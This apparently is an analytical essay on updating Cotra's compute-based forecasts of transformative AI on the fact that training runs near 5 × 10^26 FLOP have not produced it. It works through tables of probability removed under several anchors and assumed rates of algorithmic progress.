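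The evidence is also much thinner at the top of the range. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from many developers. The two documented runs near 5 × 10^26 both came from xAI, so they tested only one company's approach. Other developers have probably caught up since. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

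### Whether anyone has reached 10^27 FLOP

So far, a training run of 10^27 FLOP has only been inferred, not documented. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would train such a model before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). A developer's statement or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI would settle the question.

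Developers have the hardware for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Twenty such runs add up to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could supply 10^27 FLOP in about two and a half months. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about five weeks. The calculation adds up separate runs, and a single run across the whole site would probably use the chips less efficiently.

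A developer with enough chips for a 10^27 run may still have better uses for them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's You that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. OpenAI, which had about 500,000 at the time, would have had to use around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. This objection weakens as companies buy more chips. By late 2026 the largest site had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, so a 10^27 run would occupy a much smaller share of a leading developer's hardware.

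Somebody has therefore quite likely passed 10^27 FLOP, but a careful update should start from 5 × 10^26 and treat 10^27 as a variation. The two figures differ by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

### The cut in physical FLOP

In 2020, Cotra gave a requirement of 10^26 FLOP a likelihood of 0.75, because companies could have bought that much compute but nobody had. Several developers have probably used that much by now, and TAI has not followed. Ruling out every requirement up to the size of the largest training run so far would lower the likelihood to 0.

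The table applies such a cut to three bell curves. The first approximates the Lifetime Anchor and is the same curve used in the discussion of the 2020 report, with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of three OOM. The second approximates the Short Horizon hypothesis, with a median of 10^31 FLOP and a standard deviation of 4.5 OOM. It fits well, since Cotra's original rule removes 10% of it, the same share the rule removed from her distribution. The third is Barnett's 2023 distribution, centred on 10^32 FLOP.

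| Distribution | Removed at 5 × 10^26 | Removed at 10^27 | Median after the cut at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 46% | 50% | 10^29.0 |
| Short Horizon | 17% | 19% | 10^32.1 |
| Barnett | 4% | 5% | 10^32.2 |

The largest training runs now use close to the Lifetime Anchor's median compute, so ruling out the amounts already tried removes about half of that distribution. Barnett's median rises by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude.

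These figures assume that any amount of compute sufficient for TAI would already have produced it visibly. If a forecaster puts the chance of this at only 80% for every level below the frontier, the probability removed from each distribution falls by a fifth. The Lifetime Anchor then loses 37% of its probability, instead of 46%, when training runs reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For levels that only xAI has documented, a value well below 80% would be reasonable.

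If Cotra's sloping rule replaced a hard cut, moving all four OOM of it up to the present frontier would go too far. The slope allowed for compute that companies could afford but had not bought. Its top end, 10^27 FLOP, would have cost about $10 billion in 2020. A slope starting at Grok 4 would end at 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Raising Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar by 49% a year gives about 1.3 × 10^18 in 2026, so a run that size would cost almost $4 trillion. No company could have paid for it, so its absence is not evidence about the requirement.

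A slope one order of magnitude wide is easier to defend, since 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $4 billion. It removes 53% of the Lifetime curve, compared with 70% for the slope four orders of magnitude wide. As developers spend closer to the limit of what they can afford, the gap between completed and affordable runs shrinks, so forecasters need a narrower slope.

### The cut in effective FLOP

The physical cut is the wrong one for Cotra's distributions, which state the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 had the benefit of about five more years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by a factor g each year, its effective compute in 2020 terms is

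5 × 10^26 × g^5.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Removed from Lifetime Anchor | Removed from Short Horizon | Short Horizon median afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (physical FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 46% | 17% | 10^32.0 |
| 1.3x | 2 × 10^27 | 54% | 20% | 10^32.2 |
| 2x | 1.6 × 10^28 | 66% | 27% | 10^32.5 |
| 3x | 1.2 × 10^29 | 76% | 34% | 10^33.0 |
| 6x | 4 × 10^30 | 88% | 46% | 10^33.8 |

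The lowest nonzero rate of algorithmic progress, 1.3x a year, is close to what Cotra assumed. The other rates span Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 6x. Depending on the rate, the frontier shifts by more than three OOM and the Short Horizon loss ranges from 20% to 46%. Whether a 10^27 FLOP run has happened matters little by comparison. If algorithms improved 3x a year throughout, a run of that size completed at the end of 2026 would be equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. It would raise the loss from 34% to 42%, mostly because of the better algorithms.

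Recent estimates of the rate agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three: a halving of the compute needed every eight months (2.8x a year) from Epoch AI, about 3x a year from Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess of about 4x a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Over five years, the lowest and highest differ by about 0.75 OOM, much less than the range in the table.

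But they measure progress on what language models already do. The update depends on how fast the compute requirement for TAI has fallen, which nobody can measure without a transformative model. Cotra gave two reasons to expect that rate to be slower, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. Researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but have to approach TAI through substitutes. TAI may also depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, and progress on one might not help with the others. Both objections still apply. Someone who accepts 3x for language models could reasonably use 2x for TAI, and would then remove 27% of the Short Horizon distribution instead of 34%.

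The weights on the hypotheses also change, as they did in 2020, but a forecaster who starts from Cotra's final weights must leave out the evidence she already counted. Her rule left 73% of the Lifetime stand-in and 90% of the Short Horizon one. At 3x a year, 24% and 66% remain. The additional evidence therefore multiplies the Lifetime Anchor's weight by 0.24/0.73, or 0.33, and Short Horizon's by 0.66/0.90, or 0.74, before rescaling. Cotra gave Short Horizon four times the weight of the Lifetime Anchor, and this update raises the ratio to about nine.

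Barnett's distribution changes less when compute is adjusted for algorithmic progress, because it assumes 2023 algorithms and Grok 4 came only two years later. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which rules out 7% of the probability in his distribution.

### How better algorithms reopen low compute levels

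As Cotra noted, better algorithms can make physical compute levels plausible again after earlier failures had ruled them out. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a task that needed all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need 1.7 × 10^26 a year later and about 2 × 10^25 after three years. If nobody trained a larger model or repeated training runs at the old sizes with new methods, the range of physical FLOP that past failures exclude would shrink by about half an order of magnitude a year.

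Developers keep training models at those sizes, so the evidence stays current. Because algorithms improve, a model can also extend the tested range without setting a record for physical compute. At the end of 2026, a run of 10^26 FLOP would match Grok 4's effective compute if algorithms had improved 3x a year for a year and a half. The effective frontier has therefore probably risen since 2025, even if Grok 4 remains the largest run by physical compute. A forecaster who waits for a documented 10^27 run before updating again will miss that increase.

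The reopening of physical levels doesn't undo the earlier update, because the region below the effective frontier remains excluded in 2020 FLOP.

### Why dates came earlier while requirements rose

Each cut raises the median compute requirement, which on its own should make forecasts later. Forecasts have nevertheless moved much earlier, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the median requirement.

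Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to growth rates. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's later model of AI takeoff (2023) with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7x a year, from 3.6x more physical compute and 3.0x better algorithms. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected a total of 3.6x a year.

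That last figure looks like a slip, since it is also the article's figure for the actual growth in physical compute. Cotra's long-run assumptions add up to about 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5x, and Crox gives about 2.5x for Davidson's model. The article's own description of the distance to cover, 12 OOM, allows a rough check:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | OOM a year | Years to cover 12 OOM | Date, starting in 2020 |
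|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was 2052, which fits 2.5x and not 3.6x. The correction makes her underestimate of growth larger, so it strengthens Alexander's conclusion.

He calls algorithmic progress the place "where all the action was". Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's image-recognition study, which Davidson also used, and then assumed slower progress for TAI. Later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and the image benchmark was easy. Even the study's rate is only 1.7x a year, so removing her adjustment would not have been enough to correct her forecast.

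Physical compute also contributed more than his remark implies. Cotra's long-run growth rates are about 1.9x a year for physical compute and about 1.3x for algorithms, which fall short of 3.6x and 3.0x by 0.29 and 0.35 OOM a year. She did not account for training runs getting longer, according to the article, and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

The Short Horizon hypothesis shows how the two changes combine. The 2025 column assumes that algorithms improved 3x a year.

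| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier in 2020 FLOP | 10^23.5 (GPT-3) | 10^29.1 (Grok 4) |
| Median requirement after the cut | 10^31.6 | 10^33.0 |
| Distance to the median | 8.1 OOM | 3.9 OOM |
| Growth per year | 0.40 OOM | 1.03 OOM |
| Years to reach the median | 20 | 3.8 |

The median requirement rose by 1.4 OOM, while the frontier rose by 5.6. If the forecaster had made no further cut after 2020, the distance in 2025 would have been 2.5 OOM and the wait 2.4 years. The absence of TAI therefore added about 1.4 years to the estimated wait, while faster growth shortened it by more than ten years. The calculation covers only one hypothesis, to which Cotra gave a 20% weight, and assumes that growth doesn't slow, so it is not a forecast of TAI.

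The growth rate and the cut must use the same estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the date comes sooner, but Grok 4 also tested requirements up to 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Including that progress in the growth rate but making the cut in physical FLOP would lower the median to 10^32.0 and the wait to 2.8 years, which is a year too short.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism that Astral Codex Ten endorses. Cotra's model treated the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and price-performance as single values rather than distributions, so it was overconfident about dates. It gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median forecast. If the model had treated the growth rates as uncertain, it could have been updated on two developments since 2020. Compute and algorithms grew fast, which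 favours early dates, and TAI did not arrive at the levels reached, which favours higher requirements.

### Whether the choice of anchor matters

Critics of Cotra's report focused on her biological anchors, particularly the use of evolution. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average, so keeping only that anchor would barely change the model's dates.

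Fast growth also supports him by making the forecast date depend less on the choice of anchor, provided that growth continues long enough to reach both the Short and Long Horizon medians. These medians, 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, are seven OOM apart. Covering that gap would take about 17 years at Cotra's growth rate, but less than seven at 10.7x a year.

The argument works for the median date but not for near-term probabilities, which depend on the low end of the distribution. If the effective frontier is at 10^29.1 FLOP in 2020 terms, and the Medium Horizon hypothesis has the same width as the Short Horizon stand-in, then after a hard cut the chance of TAI in the next OOM is 38% under the Lifetime Anchor, 13% under Short Horizon and 6% under Medium Horizon. Averaging the anchors doesn't cancel these differences, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to the lowest anchor.

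Alexander also considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out, because models now complete tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. This conflates two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's effective horizon concerns feedback during training, whereas METR's concerns the tasks a trained model can complete. If a model learned mostly from short-horizon training and then completed hours of work, that would be evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than expected. Training runs so far rule out between a fifth and a half of the Short Horizon distribution, which is substantial but far from a refutation.

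### Conditioning on absence in models from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's 2023 arrival-rate model is still the clearest example of a forecast that explicitly updates its distribution over compute requirements on the absence of TAI. Most newer models project forward from what AI can do now, which accounts for that absence less explicitly.

In Crox's review, faster growth alone moved full automation in Davidson's model from about 2040 to 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement based on what existing models could do, which moved the date to about 2030. He assumed that the leading models of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, full automation needs about six orders of magnitude more compute than 1% automation. On those assumptions, full automation needs about 2 ×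 10^32 FLOP, rather than the 10^36 the model originally assumed.

The requirement in this forecast fell by almost four orders of magnitude over a period in which updating on absence alone would have raised it. The two results are compatible because Crox also used evidence from partial automation, which he judged much stronger than the evidence from absence. His method builds the requirement upwards from models that already exist and fall short, so it leaves no probability below the frontier for a hard cut to remove. The forecast's weak point is the 2.5% figure, which he chose from a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

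The absence of transformative AI still helps in choosing between his scenarios. The most aggressive one assumed that 2024 models could automate 10% of research tasks and that the remaining distance was shorter, and it predicted that AI would fully automate all tasks by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A forecaster who gave the aggressive scenario serious weight in 2025 should now move most of that weight to the slower ones, just as reaching a level of compute without transformative AI shifts weight between Cotra's anchors.

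In a review of the technical report on GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy, Greenblatt describes it as an integrated mathematical model of AI takeoff that includes considerations earlier models left out. He thinks it better represents how companies earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories. These feedbacks affect how fast compute becomes available, but not how much compute automation needs. Starting a simulation in a world without TAI doesn't revise that requirement either, so a distribution from 2020 or 2023 used in such a model still needs to be updated for the training runs completed since.

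The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates recent AI progress and relates effective compute to the length of task that models can complete, called their time horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months to begin serious self-improvement. The extrapolation starts from current models, so it needs no separate correction for the absence of such AI so far.

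A forecaster who replaces FLOP with the time horizon models need for serious self-improvement still has to update if models reach longer horizons and self-improvement hasn't started. Suppose the forecaster spreads probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over required horizons from one hour to 1,000 hours. When models pass ten hours without starting serious self-improvement, a hard cut removes the third of the probability below ten hours, and each of the two remaining factors of ten rises from 33% to 50%.
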